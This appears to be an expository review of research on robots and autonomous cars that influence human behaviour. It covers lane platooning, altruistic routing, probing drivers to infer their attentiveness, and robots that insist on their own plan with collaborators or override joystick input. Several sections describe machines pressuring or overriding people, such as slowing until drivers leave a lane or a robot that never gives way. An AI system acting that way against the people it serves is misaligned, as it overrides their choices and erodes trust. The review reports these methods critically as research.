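Lazar and colleagues give a realistic example with *L* = 4, *h* = 30 and *s* = 11, which can be read as meters. When half the cars are autonomous, each car takes up an average of 29.25 meters of lane if the order is random and 24.5 meters if the autonomous cars form a platoon. Platooning therefore increases the number of cars in a kilometer of lane by 19 percent, from about 34 to 41. With these dimensions, the gain peaks at about 20 percent, when roughly 60 percent of the cars are autonomous. It is smaller when very few cars are autonomous, because there is hardly anything to rearrange, and when very many are, because most of them already follow one another.

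The researchers also proved that no arrangement of autonomous cars can more than double the capacity achieved by spreading them evenly over the lanes in random order. Reaching that limit would require cars of zero length with no gap between them, so the 20 percent figure is more useful.

Mixing the cars evenly across lanes is the worst way to assign them. In the best assignment for randomly ordered cars, at most one lane contains both kinds of car. Sorting the cars within that mixed lane adds less, at most 9 percent on a two-lane road and 6 percent on a three-lane road, by the paper's formula and with the same dimensions. The size of this gain matters because each additional rearrangement interferes more with human drivers.

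Capacity isn't the same as travel time. Lazar and colleagues use a standard traffic formula in which

travel time = time on an empty road × [1 + 0.15 × (volume / capacity)⁴]

Raising capacity by 20 percent while traffic volume stays the same divides the delay due to congestion by 1.2⁴, or about 2. The effect on the whole trip depends on how bad the congestion was. On a road that takes 10 minutes to drive when empty, the trip falls from 11.5 minutes to 10.7 if traffic equals the road's original capacity, and from about 17.6 minutes to 13.7 if traffic is 50 percent above it. The formula holds traffic volume fixed, so it leaves out any new drivers the faster road attracts.

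To reach the better arrangement, the autonomous cars first move to their assigned lanes. They can merge into small gaps because each one predicts that the driver behind will slow down. Then, starting from the leftmost lane, each autonomous car in a lane reserved for autonomous cars checks for a human driver behind it. If it finds one, it tries to make that driver move right, typically by slowing down until the driver loses patience. Finally, the autonomous cars left in the mixed lane form platoons, sometimes by trading places with cars in the next lane.

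Lazar and colleagues simulated 20 cars on a two-lane road with various shares of autonomous cars. Capacity was mostly between the theoretical value for cars in random order and the value for the best possible arrangement. A few runs exceeded this theoretical maximum, because the formula counts the gap in front of the leading car and 20 cars are too few for that to average out. When a large share of the cars were autonomous, capacity was closer to the value for random order. The researchers attributed this to the planner, which handles one autonomous car at a time and accounts for each car's influence on only one human driver. Even with these simplifications, the simulation needed up to 36 gigabytes of memory.

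Here traffic as a whole benefits, but the drivers whom the autonomous cars obstruct are delayed. The capacity figure measures how many cars fit on the road, so it leaves out the time each driver spent behind a car that had slowed down on purpose. The human drivers in these tests were also simulated, using reward functions from the 2016 work, and Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that differences between people could greatly affect the results. If real drivers react less than the model predicts, as they did in Sadigh's simulator, the autonomous cars would probably need longer to clear a lane, or would leave some drivers in it.

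### Sending some cars the long way

Autonomous cars can also relieve congestion through the routes they take, without obstructing anyone. *Altruistic Autonomy* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2018) studies parallel roads that lead to the same destination. In its model, human drivers take the quickest road, but some altruistic users of autonomous cars accept a longer trip to keep the direct road clear. Traffic is in equilibrium when nobody would switch roads. In simulations of individual vehicles, average travel time in the best altruistic equilibrium was a quarter of that in the worst selfish one.

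That comparison is between the worst case without altruism and the best case with it, so altruism may not explain the whole gap. A road can carry the same number of cars per hour whether traffic is fast and sparse or slow and dense. For example, 15 cars per kilometer moving at 100 kilometers per hour and 60 cars per kilometer moving at 25 both amount to 1,500 cars per hour, but a 10-kilometer trip takes 6 minutes in the first case and 24 in the second.

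Suppose 1,500 cars per hour want to make this trip and the only alternative is a longer highway that takes 24 minutes. If the short highway is flowing freely, nobody wants to leave it. If it is jammed, nobody saves time by leaving it. Both outcomes are selfish equilibria, but one takes four times as long as the other, so the factor of four doesn't measure what altruism alone would achieve. In a later overview, Sadigh confirms that the gap between the best and worst selfish equilibria can be arbitrarily large.

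Altruism makes a difference when more travelers want to take the short highway than it can carry without slowing down. Selfish travelers start using the long highway only when the short one has become just as slow. If enough passengers in autonomous cars take the long highway anyway, the short one can keep flowing. Those passengers then spend 24 minutes on the road so that everyone else, including the human drivers, can spend 6. Sadigh describes one way to compensate them, in which a ride-hailing service charges different prices for faster and slower routes.

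In theory, even a very small degree of altruism can improve traffic by an arbitrarily large amount on some roads, but parallel roads are a favorable case. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) proves that adding altruistic travelers to a selfish population won't worsen congestion in certain series-parallel networks, which consist entirely of roads joined end to end or side by side. The guarantee requires that every traveler can use every route and that the network is resistant to Braess's paradox (in which adding a road slows everyone down). City grids generally aren't series-parallel, because cross streets link one route to another, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them.

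### Robotaxis on public roads

The capacity limits and routing guarantees are theoretical, and the other results come from simulations or from people in a simulator, but Waymo's robotaxis deal with real drivers every day. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told The Wall Street Journal that the company had to make its cars drive more assertively to expand on San Francisco's busy streets. He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

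That is a claim that everyone benefits, since a hesitant robotaxi also holds up the people behind it. The claim is plausible, but Ludwick's statement doesn't include measurements of delay before and after the change. The other accounts describe what people saw. WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), an NPR interview with the Journal's reporter, opens with sightings of abrupt lane changes, illegal U-turns and risky maneuvers. In *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, Wilkins quotes a comparison to an aggressive New York taxi driver and argues that the change undermines the company's case for safety.

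Little of this behavior relies on changing what other people do, which is the kind of influence that matters for these planners. The Journal describes a Waymo that surprised a pedestrian crossing in front of it by starting to accelerate as soon as he had cleared the front of the car, but the maneuver didn't require him to do anything differently. An illegal U-turn doesn't depend on anyone's reaction either. An abrupt lane change might, if the planner predicted that the driver behind would brake, but an onlooker can't tell whether it did.

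None of these accounts shows that Waymo's cars use a planner that predicts how drivers will respond to each maneuver it considers, and none measures how other drivers changed their behavior.

*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) put people in a virtual-reality driving simulator, where they met autonomous cars at intersections where it was unclear who should yield. Some cars always yielded, some never did, and some responded to the driver's behavior in ways modeled on human driving. People had significantly better experiences with the responsive cars than with those that followed a fixed rule. The result concerns how the encounter felt, not how long it took, but it suggests that drivers care about whether a car reacts to them as well as whether it lets them through.

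## Actions that reveal what kind of partner the robot faces

The 2016 planner predicts every driver with the same reward weights, but some drivers gladly make room for a merging car, some never brake, and some are too distracted to react. The car can tell them apart by taking an action that they react to differently. *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to plan such actions automatically, and Sadigh's dissertation describes the method in full.

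### Rewarding the car for learning

A car that estimates a driver's weights during an encounter has to plan with part of the situation hidden. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Solving it exactly would give the best balance between acting on what the car already believes and acting to learn more, but the computation takes far too long. Many earlier planners used their current estimate and updated it from whatever the person happened to do, without deliberately acting to learn more. Sadigh's planner instead includes an explicit reward for learning.

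The possible weights form a continuous range, so the car considers only a few sets, each representing a type of driver. Sadigh's tests use two types, attentive and distracted. Sadigh derived both from weights learned from recorded driving, adjusting them by hand so that the distracted driver puts less weight on avoiding collisions. The car assumes that the driver's type stays the same whatever the car does.

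After each reaction the car updates its belief *b*:

new *b*(type) ∝ old *b*(type) × probability that this type would act as the driver just did

The sign ∝ means that the car rescales the results to add up to 1. As in the learning method, the probability that a person of a given type chooses an action grows exponentially with the action's score under that type's weights.

To reward learning, the planner needs a measure of how uncertain the belief is. Sadigh uses entropy:

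*H*(*b*) = −Σ *b*(type) × log *b*(type)

Entropy is zero when the car is certain of the type. With two types it is highest when each has a probability of 0.5, and if the logarithm has base 2, that maximum is 1 bit. The car's reward at each step then becomes

λ × [*H*(belief now) − *H*(belief after the reaction)] + ordinary reward

where λ sets how much a bit of information is worth compared with progress and safety. The car can't know the reaction in advance, so the planner predicts one for each type and weights the results by its current belief.

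### What a nudge is worth

This example, with invented numbers, shows how this reward leads to probing. The car starts by assigning a probability of 0.5 to each type of driver. It can stay in its lane or nudge toward the next one, then see whether the driver there slows down.

| Car's action | Attentive driver slows | Distracted driver slows | Expected entropy afterwards | Expected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
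| Stay in lane | 30% | 20% | 0.990 bits | 0.010 bits |
| Nudge | 80% | 20% | 0.722 bits | 0.278 bits |

If the car nudges and the driver slows, the probability that the driver is attentive rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. If the driver doesn't slow, it falls to 0.2. Either way, the entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.722 bits, so the expected information gain from nudging is 0.278 bits. Staying in its lane gains the car almost no information, because both types of driver mostly carry on as before.

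Suppose each nudge lowers the car's ordinary reward by 1 point. The car then nudges only if λ × (0.278 − 0.010) exceeds 1, so λ must be above about 3.7. At λ = 4 it nudges once and stops, because a second nudge would reduce entropy by only 0.182 bits on average, worth 0.73 points, which is less than the point it would lose. A single reaction can also leave the car less certain than before. If the driver slowed at the first nudge but not at a second, the car's belief would return to 0.5.

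Sadigh chose λ, the weight on the reward for information, by experiment. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, object that such a weight is hard to tune and can make performance inconsistent. Their planner drops the separate reward and looks ahead through a tree of possible reactions, taking into account how the car would use what it learned. In one illustration, the car plans for two steps in which it keeps learning, then four more in which it acts on the result.

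For example, merging ahead might score 10 points with an attentive driver and −30 with a distracted one, while waiting scores 0. If the probability that the driver is attentive is 0.5, merging has an expected score of −10, so the car waits. Half the time, a nudge raises that probability to 0.8, and merging then has an expected score of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. The rest of the time, the car still waits. The nudge therefore adds 1 point on average, and the car should nudge only if the penalty for doing so is less than 1 point. If the car has no reason to change lanes, knowing the driver's type doesn't improve its score, so the planner doesn't nudge, whereas a planner with a large fixed λ would.

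### Eight drivers and a phone game

Sadigh compared active and passive ways of estimating whether a driver was attentive in three situations. The active car nudged into the driver's lane on a highway, braked slightly in front of the driver, or inched forward at an intersection. The passive car only avoided collisions and updated its estimate from the driver's behavior. With simulated drivers who followed the model exactly, active estimation was more accurate in every situation, and passive estimation sometimes classified distracted drivers as attentive or the reverse.

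Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in the same two-dimensional simulator as the earlier study. Each drove both attentively, when told to watch the road and avoid collisions, and distractedly, while playing a phone game. The car's estimated probability that a driver was attentive, averaged over active and passive estimation, was .66 for attentive drivers and .34 for distracted ones. Active estimation produced a higher value of this probability than passive estimation for attentive drivers and a lower one for distracted drivers, and all four combinations differed significantly (p < 0.0001).

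The drivers' behavior explains the difference. When the car nudged or braked, attentive drivers stayed farther from it than distracted ones. When it inched into the intersection, attentive drivers tended to slow down and not cross. These differences were much smaller with the passive car, which gave people little to react to. As the active car learned that a driver was distracted, it returned to its lane, braked less hard in front of the driver, and at the intersection stopped or even backed up to let the driver through.

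The study measured how accurate the car's estimate of the driver's type was, but not whether the car or the driver saved time. It also compared only two extremes. A driver who glances at a phone now and then would be harder to classify, and the car had no third type for such a driver.

Sadigh also reports that during the experiments the car's ordinary reward function, which traded safety against reaching a goal, sometimes led the car dangerously close to the person's vehicle, into collisions or off the road. These failures are especially serious when the car is probing a driver. A nudge shows whether the driver is watching because an attentive driver will move to avoid a crash. If the driver isn't watching, the car must rely on that same reward function to avoid the crash itself.

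### Finding out what a driver wants before steering them

A passive car can also misjudge a driver because its own behavior restricts what the driver can do. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) simulates a human driver following a robot car that travels at 20 meters per second. The driver wants to go 25, but the robot car is in the way. After 50 seconds, a robot car that only watched estimated the driver's desired speed at 19.86, close to its own speed. A robot car that alternated five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing estimated it at 23.56.

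The probing car assigned probabilities to 30 candidate speeds and chose actions that were likely to change those probabilities as much as possible. Once its estimate passed a cutoff of 23 meters per second, the car stopped probing and started influencing the driver. It slowed down to block the driver next to a wide gap in the faster lane, and the driver changed lanes and went about 20 percent faster. The maneuver also forced the cars already in that lane to adjust their speeds. The passive car never began this maneuver because its estimate stayed below the cutoff.

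In a second simulation, the lane was ending, and the robot car moved over first to open a gap for the simulated driver behind it. To do this, it had to estimate how much distance the driver liked to keep. Probing gave about 48 meters, and watching gave about 109. Wang and colleagues cite an average of about 42 meters in recorded highway traffic at that speed, while the simulated driver's formula sets a target of at least 2 + 1.5 × 20 = 32 meters. With the smaller estimate, the robot car didn't have to slow as much. Total acceleration and braking fell by 40 percent for the robot car, 14 percent for the driver behind it and 38 percent for the surrounding traffic.

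All the drivers were simulated, and their preferences never changed.

### Leading a person to show their goal

A cook who fetches a tomato could be making any of several dishes. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* looks for critical decision points, which are moments when different goals require different next steps. The robot has a list of possible goals and, for each one, a set of ways a person might pursue it. To score a situation, it compares the next actions expected under each pair of goals and adds up the differences. The person's next move reveals nothing if four goals all require moving right, but reveals the goal completely if each requires moving in a different direction (up, down, left or right).

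In the collaborative test, a robot and a simulated person take turns preparing one of 30 recipes, and only the person knows which. Salad and stew, for example, share many ingredients. The robot gathers the shared ingredients but doesn't put them into the pan or the bowl. The person then has to put the kale into one or the other, which shows whether the dish is a stew or a salad.

At each turn, the robot looks up to four actions ahead and considers only the five most likely actions at each point. It favors actions that are useful for many recipes and that lead the person to make informative moves. Favoring widely useful actions protects against mistakes, since fetching a spoon is rarely wasted even if the robot is wrong about the recipe.

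A recipe takes 18.7 steps on average if nobody makes a mistake. The researchers counted the extra steps over all 30 recipes, with three trials:

| Robot's method | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Maximizing information gain, adapted from Sadigh's method | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation, which infers the goal and helps with the likeliest one | 11.0 |

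The new method usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle. According to the researchers, information gain did worse because it tends to choose specific actions too early. Such an action can make the robot's belief more certain but be useless for the actual dish. In a trial with a real robot arm, for example, the information gain method fetched an onion for a smoothie.

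The rules of the task also helped. Neither partner could wait or repeat an action, so once the shared steps ran out, the simulated person had to take a step specific to their recipe. This person also never made mistakes or changed their mind. In a real kitchen, someone could pause to see what the robot does next.

The study recruited no participants, and one of the researchers played the cook in two trials with the robot arm. The new method needed one extra step for a kale and tomato smoothie and three for a nut and chocolate parfait, while the other methods needed seven to ten.

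The competitive test was a game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots, one autonomous and one standing in for a person. The hider followed one of several secret routes and took evasive action whenever it saw the seeker. The seeker used this reaction by showing itself to drive the hider toward a place where the possible routes split, then moving out of sight. When the hider resumed its route, its direction revealed which one it was following.

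This worked faster than searching at random or chasing the hider directly in all four simulated environments. In 30 games with real robots, with a researcher steering the hider along set routes, the seeker needed 27 time steps on average. Random search took 39 steps longer and chasing took 24 longer. Chasing did poorly in simulation because the hider kept seeing the seeker and evading it, which made the hider's route harder to infer.

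### Probing under a risk limit

Chakravarty and colleagues explicitly limit how badly a probe may turn out, which neither of these methods does. Their planner probes and influences the driver at the same time. The car keeps one belief about the driver's intent, which in a merge is aggressive, neutral or cooperative, and another about how the driver carries it out, and it updates both from the same observation.

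The probing term in the planner's objective favors actions that should reduce the entropy of these beliefs. (The printed formula has a minus sign that would reward uncertainty, but the text makes clear that the aim is to reduce it.) The influence term compares the car's own predicted motion with preset targets for safe, cooperative driving. Each target specifies an average and an allowed spread, and the technique of controlling both is called covariance steering. The car steers its own motion toward the target and relies on the other driver to respond, since the influence term doesn't score that driver's behavior directly. The planner works out the best action for each combination of intent and way of driving, then averages these actions, weighted by each combination's probability.

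The risk limit uses conditional value-at-risk, the average penalty across the worst outcomes. For each kind of behavior, the planner simulates 100 possible futures and averages the penalties of the worst five. It rejects any action for which this average exceeds a threshold. If 95 futures have a penalty of 1 point each and five have a penalty of 20, the overall average is only 1.95, but the average of the worst five is 20. With a threshold of 10, the planner rejects that action no matter how much the car would learn from it.

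Chakravarty and colleagues simulated 500 merges with each of four planners:

| Planner | Probes | Limits risk | Merges completed safely | Average time to merge | Average gap to other vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | 82% | 6.80 s | 9.54 m |
| Risk-aware planner (CC-MPC) | No | Yes | 87% | 4.72 s | 9.84 m |
| Probing planner (AP-MP) | Yes | No | 92% | 5.25 s | 8.10 m |
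| Chakravarty and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 96% | 2.03 s | 7.60 m |

At an intersection without signals, their planner succeeded in 94 percent of runs, compared with 78 to 88 percent for the others, and crossed in 4.14 seconds, while the others took at least 5.78. It also left the smallest gaps in both settings, which gave the other driver less room. The researchers say this is deliberate, because the car gives up spare distance whenever the estimated risk stays within the limit.

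The simulated drivers reacted predictably to every probe, which real drivers won't do. Even so, about 20 of the 500 merges (4 percent) failed. The researchers trace some failures, including crashes, to dense and very fast traffic, where the car couldn't probe enough to recognize an aggressive driver and then committed to an unsafe path. The risk limit can't reliably prevent this, because the planner estimates the worst outcomes from its predictions of the driver's behavior, which can be wrong.

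### When a probe changes the answer

Chakravarty and colleagues describe a merge in which a self-driving car is unsure of another driver's intent and probes. The driver's first reaction makes the car think the driver is more likely to be aggressive. The car's belief shifts to "neutral" when the driver adjusts speed, and to "cooperative" when the driver yields. The researchers say the probing both reveals the driver's intent and influences the driver to yield. The driver may have been cooperative from the start, or the car may have pressed an uncooperative driver until yielding was the sensible choice.

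A car can use Bayes' rule to infer a driver's type from how the driver responds to pressure, as long as it knows how strong the pressure was. Suppose a driver is equally likely to be patient or impatient, and a gentle nudge makes 80 percent of patient drivers and 20 percent of impatient ones yield. A driver who yields to the nudge is then patient with a probability of 0.8. If the car instead moves far over the line, perhaps 98 percent of patient drivers and 90 percent of impatient ones yield, so yielding raises the probability that the driver is patient only to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90) = 0.52. The firm move makes the driver's behavior highly predictable, but the car learns almost nothing about the driver from it. If the car used the percentages for a gentle nudge after a firm move, it would be far too confident that a driver who yielded was patient.

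A probe is harder to allow for when it changes the trait it is meant to measure. A nudge may make a distracted driver look up from the phone. An undecided cook may settle on a parfait because the robot has already brought out the yogurt and a glass. When Sadigh's car made room to find out whether a driver wanted to merge, it also made merging more attractive. These methods all assume that the person's type, preferences or goal stay fixed during the encounter, so the planner treats any change it causes as something that was true from the start. Wang and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption in future work.

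The other driver also learns something about the car from a nudge. At the intersection simulated by Chakravarty and colleagues, the other driver took the car's small forward movements as a commitment to cross first, and yielded. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pride and Prejudice*, model lane changes in which a single movement both signals the driver's intent and probes the other driver's preferences. When fitted to recorded traffic, their model reduced prediction error by up to 20 percent for lane changes that drivers had to make, compared with a model without communication. This suggests that people also combine signaling and probing, so a driver who yields may be responding to a signal instead of showing a settled preference.

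For a single merge, it hardly matters whether the driver opened the gap willingly or felt pushed, because the gap is equally useful. The reason matters when the car later relies on the same estimate of the driver but behaves differently, since a driver who yielded to an aggressive car may not yield to a cautious one. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) found that people in a driving simulator responded significantly differently to autonomous cars that yielded, cars that didn't, and cars that responded to them.

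The same difficulty arises inside the car. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) describes a partly automated vehicle that prompts its driver to pause a film and look at the roadworks ahead. The driver glances up and says, "I'm ready." The glance may show that the driver understands the situation, or only that they followed the prompt. Feng lists separating behavior that reveals the driver's state from behavior the vehicle induced as an open problem, and recommends randomized comparisons in simulators, with records of when the vehicle withheld a prompt. In the merging example, researchers could have the car nudge a random subset of drivers, then count how many of the others opened the gap anyway.

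## Guiding a human collaborator toward one joint plan

A person and a robot carrying a table together share a goal, whereas a merging car and the driver behind it have separate destinations. The person and the robot may still start with different plans, and neither plan works unless both follow it. If the robot has information the person lacks, it has a reason to influence the person for the sake of the task, and it has to decide how long to insist.

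In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) study a person and HERB, a mobile robot with arms, carrying a table through a door. They must first rotate the table, which they can do in either direction. One direction leaves the robot facing the door, where its forward-facing sensor has a clear view. The other leaves it facing away, which works less well. A person who doesn't know about the sensor may start with the worse plan. If the partners try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

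### A person with a short memory

The two plans are the modes in this task, and the robot needs a model of how people switch between them. In the bounded-memory adaptation model, people base their choice on only the last *k* steps. The person takes the robot's mode to be the one it followed most often in those steps. If that differs from the person's own mode, the person switches to it with probability α and otherwise keeps their own. Nikolaidis and colleagues call α the person's adaptability, which ranges from 0 for someone who never switches to 1 for someone who switches as soon as they see the robot following a different plan.

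The researchers first tried a one-step memory (*k* = 1) in a pilot with 30 people. In 23 percent of cases, the person and the robot switched directions at the same time and so still disagreed. Suppose the person turns the table left and the robot turns it right. Both switch, and then the person goes back to turning left. With *k* = 1, the robot infers that the person is adaptable because they have adopted the direction it was just using, when in fact they have returned to their original plan. With *k* = 3, the robot recognizes this and gives way. A longer memory would make the robot slower to notice a real change of mind, and the number of situations it has to plan for grows exponentially with *k*.

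### When insisting pays

If the person has the same chance α of switching after every disagreement, a switch takes 1/α disagreements on average. If the team loses 1 point per disagreement and the better plan earns 4 points more than the person's, a robot that insists until the person switches changes the team's score by 4 − 1/α points on average. That is a gain of 2 points at α = 0.5 and a loss of 6 points at α = 0.1. Insisting raises the team's average score only when α exceeds 0.25.

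The robot doesn't know a new partner's α, so it keeps a belief over five possible values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each time the person refuses to switch, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α. With the same invented payoffs, and a belief that starts out even, the robot's reasoning goes like this:

| Refusals so far | Belief in α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | Average α | Expected gain from insisting once more |
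|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.50 | +1.00 |
| 1 | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 0% | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 53%, 30%, 13%, 3%, 0% | 0.17 | −0.33 |

The robot should insist once. A second attempt only breaks even, and after two refusals the robot should give way. Further refusals would lower the average again, so it gains nothing by waiting for the person to change their mind later. If the better plan were worth 10 points, then by the same calculation the robot should insist through four refusals. How long the robot insists therefore depends on how much its designers think the better plan is worth.

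When the robot insists on its plan, each disagreement tests the person's willingness to switch, α, and gives them a reason to switch. The planner weighs both effects over the whole task. It uses a version of the POMDP in which only α is hidden. The robot can see the table's angle and the recent modes, which make up 734 situations, so with five possible values of α there are 3,670 states. The reward function has no explicit penalty for disagreeing, but disagreement keeps the table from moving, which delays rewards, and later rewards count for less. In simulation, the robot gave way to a person with α = 0 after two steps.

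### How many people switched

The researchers tested the planner online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. The table started at a slight angle that made the worse plan look closer to completion, and the researchers analyzed only the people who initially chose that plan. Each person worked with one of three robots. The first always turned the table toward the better plan, and the second used the adaptive planner. The third learned the person's preference through cross-training, in which the partners swap roles and the robot learns from what the person does in its place.

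With the adaptive robot, 57 percent of people ended up using the better plan, compared with 26 percent of those who cross-trained (p = 0.036). Everyone who worked with the robot that never gave way switched, because the task couldn't end until they did.

People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the unyielding one (p = 0.048). This is weak evidence, because the result only just reaches the usual threshold and ratings of satisfaction and of how well the partners collaborated did not differ significantly. In their comments, 20 percent of the people who worked with the unyielding robot criticized its behavior, and one called it "poorly designed." The adaptive robot's trust ratings were at most half a point lower than the cross-trained robot's on a five-point scale.

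The study assumed, but did not test, that one plan was better. Nobody lifted a table, and the robot's view of the door did not affect the task, so the study measured people's willingness to switch plans but not the time or effort that switching would save. Carrying a real object raises other problems. In *Leveraging Passive Compliance of Soft Robotics for Physical Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), over 60 percent of the people who moved objects with a soft robot reported that it moved more slowly than they wanted.

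The unyielding robot's results also show that α depends partly on the robot's behavior as well as on the person. With the adaptive robot, 43 percent of people kept to their own plan, but with the robot that never gave way, nobody kept to theirs to the end. The researchers discarded incomplete responses, so anyone who quit in frustration wouldn't appear in the data. Some people who seem completely stubborn with an adaptive robot would probably have switched if it had insisted for longer.

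### What stubborn people learned

Nikolaidis and colleagues expected that people who had seen the robot give way would trust it more and follow it more readily next time. They had 43 people do the table task in two parts, and reset the robot's estimate of each person between parts so that it would insist on its plan again. The stubborn participants did trust the robot more after the first part (p < 0.001), but only 13 percent of them, about three people out of 23, switched to its plan in the second. Overall, 47 percent of participants followed the robot's plan in the first part and 53 percent in the second, not a significant difference.

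The researchers attribute this to confidence. Stubborn participants, who had finished the task their own way, rated their ability to complete it higher afterwards. Ratings from before the task also fit this explanation, since people who trusted the robot more and were less sure of themselves were more likely to switch.

Another experiment showed that people learn how the robot responds to stubbornness. After the table task, 58 people met the robot in a simulated hallway, where each partner had to pick a side to walk on. Of those who had refused to switch in the table task, 79 percent refused again in the hallway. One explained that HERB "would eventually figure it out and move in the opposite direction." Of those who had switched in the table task, only 50 percent switched in the hallway. Some of those who didn't switch this time said they were already on the correct side, because people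 should walk on the right. Behavior in the table task only weakly predicted behavior in the hallway, explaining about 12 percent of the variation.

The method also works the same way in the hallway, where the robot's plan isn't better for anyone. The researchers gave the robot the same preferred side as each participant so that the two would conflict. In a separate test with 65 people, 48 percent moved over for the robot.

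A robot can avoid such conflicts by adapting to the person. *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) had 32 people do a painting task with four versions of a robot, for seven rounds each. People preferred the versions that adjusted where they worked to suit the person, and said these got in the way less. This is enough when the person's plan is good, but it can't help a person who has started with a poor one.

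### Sharing control of a robot arm

In the table task, the table stops moving when the person and the robot disagree. But when a person steers an assistive robot arm with a joystick, only the arm's movement affects the task. A planner that values only success would therefore ignore the joystick, as Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*. They add a penalty for every step on which the robot seems to be pursuing a different goal from the person's. The size of the penalty depends on how likely the person is to interpret the arm's recent movements that way.

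In their example with two bottles, the person steers toward the left one, but the robot rates the right one as better, perhaps because the left one is too heavy. The robot first moves straight ahead. If this movement fits both bottles equally well, the robot incurs only half the penalty, and it can watch whether the person begins to steer right. If the person keeps the joystick to the left, the robot goes left.

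The researchers tested this with 51 people. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) reports that the adaptive robot performed significantly better than one that followed each person's preference, and that people trusted the two about equally. A third robot, which always went to the right bottle, scored highest by definition, but people trusted it less. This is the clearest sign in these studies that overriding people lowers their trust even when the robot is right about the task.

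Newer systems try to reduce disagreement by making the robot's intention easier to recognize. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes a robot that conveys its intention to the operator through a guidance field, and 10 of 12 participants preferred it to the two other methods they tried. People also value control for its own sake. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), people felt safer, but also more tired, when they controlled the robot completely than when it tracked their intentions and acted on them.

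### Letting the person see the robot fail

In the table-carrying model, the person either adopts the robot's plan or doesn't, and never learns why it is better. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) extends the planner to let the robot speak. The robot can ask the person to turn the table clockwise or say that it thinks it knows the best way, but neither remark explains that the robot's plan is better because of the sensor.

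Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, instead model a person who learns what the robot can and can't do by watching it. The partners clear a table together. The person puts cups in a blue bin, and the robot can pick up one or two bottles. The person doesn't know that the robot may knock the blue bin off the table when it reaches for the nearer bottle, or that the farther bottle is too heavy for it to lift unless someone empties out the water. The score is the number of objects in the bins at the end of a round:

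| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tries to pick up both | 0 | 0 | 4 |

This is a leader-follower game in which both partners receive the same score, but the person responds according to what they believe the payoffs are, which may be wrong. At first, they see no reason to do anything but clear cups. After each round, they have a probability α of learning the true payoffs for the action the robot has just taken. The researchers set α at 0.9, which is not the probability that the person adopts the robot's plan.

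Suppose the partners play three rounds. If the robot tries for both bottles every time, it fails in the first round and scores 0. Its expected score is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 in the second round and 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 in the third, for a total of 7.56. Picking up only the nearer bottle each time would score 1 + 2.8 + 2.98 = 6.78, and doing nothing would score 6. Trying for both bottles every time is therefore the best plan, even though the robot can predict that it will fail in the first round.

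A planner based on the older idea of complete adaptation assumes that one round can teach the person everything. It has the robot pick up the nearer bottle first and then go for both, for a predicted total of 1 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 8.56. But someone who has only seen the bin fall has no reason to empty a bottle. The second round then scores 0, and the expected total is 4.6.

Sixty people recruited on a university campus played three rounds with a real robot. When the robot couldn't tell directly whether the person had learned, the team's average score was 42 percent higher with the new model than with the complete-adaptation model. When the experimenter asked people what they would do next and told the robot their answers, it was 52 percent higher. As the new model predicts, six of the ten people in one complete-adaptation group didn't empty the bottle in the second round, because they hadn't seen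 the robot struggle with it.

People learned somewhat more slowly than the researchers had assumed. After seeing the robot fail once, 73 percent emptied the bottle in the next round, compared with the assumed 90 percent, though everyone did so by the third. The experimenter also helped them by saying when the robot had failed, passing on its error message about motor torque, and briefly explaining what torque is. People who only saw the arm stop might have taken longer to work out why.

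Failing on purpose is worthwhile only if enough rounds remain to benefit from it. Nikolaidis and colleagues prove that if the robot can observe whether the person has learned, it should stop teaching for good once the person understands one of its actions, and then stick with the best action they understand. If a more valuable action was worth teaching, the robot should have taught it earlier, when more rounds were left. This makes the best policy quick to compute. But if the robot has to infer what the person has learned, the number of states grows as 3 to the power of the number of robot actions.

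After the failure, the person knows what the robot can lift and can predict its behavior better, which in turn makes the person easier for the robot to predict. The robot changes what people do by giving them accurate information, whereas a driver who brakes for a nudging car is responding to pressure.

### Handing over an object

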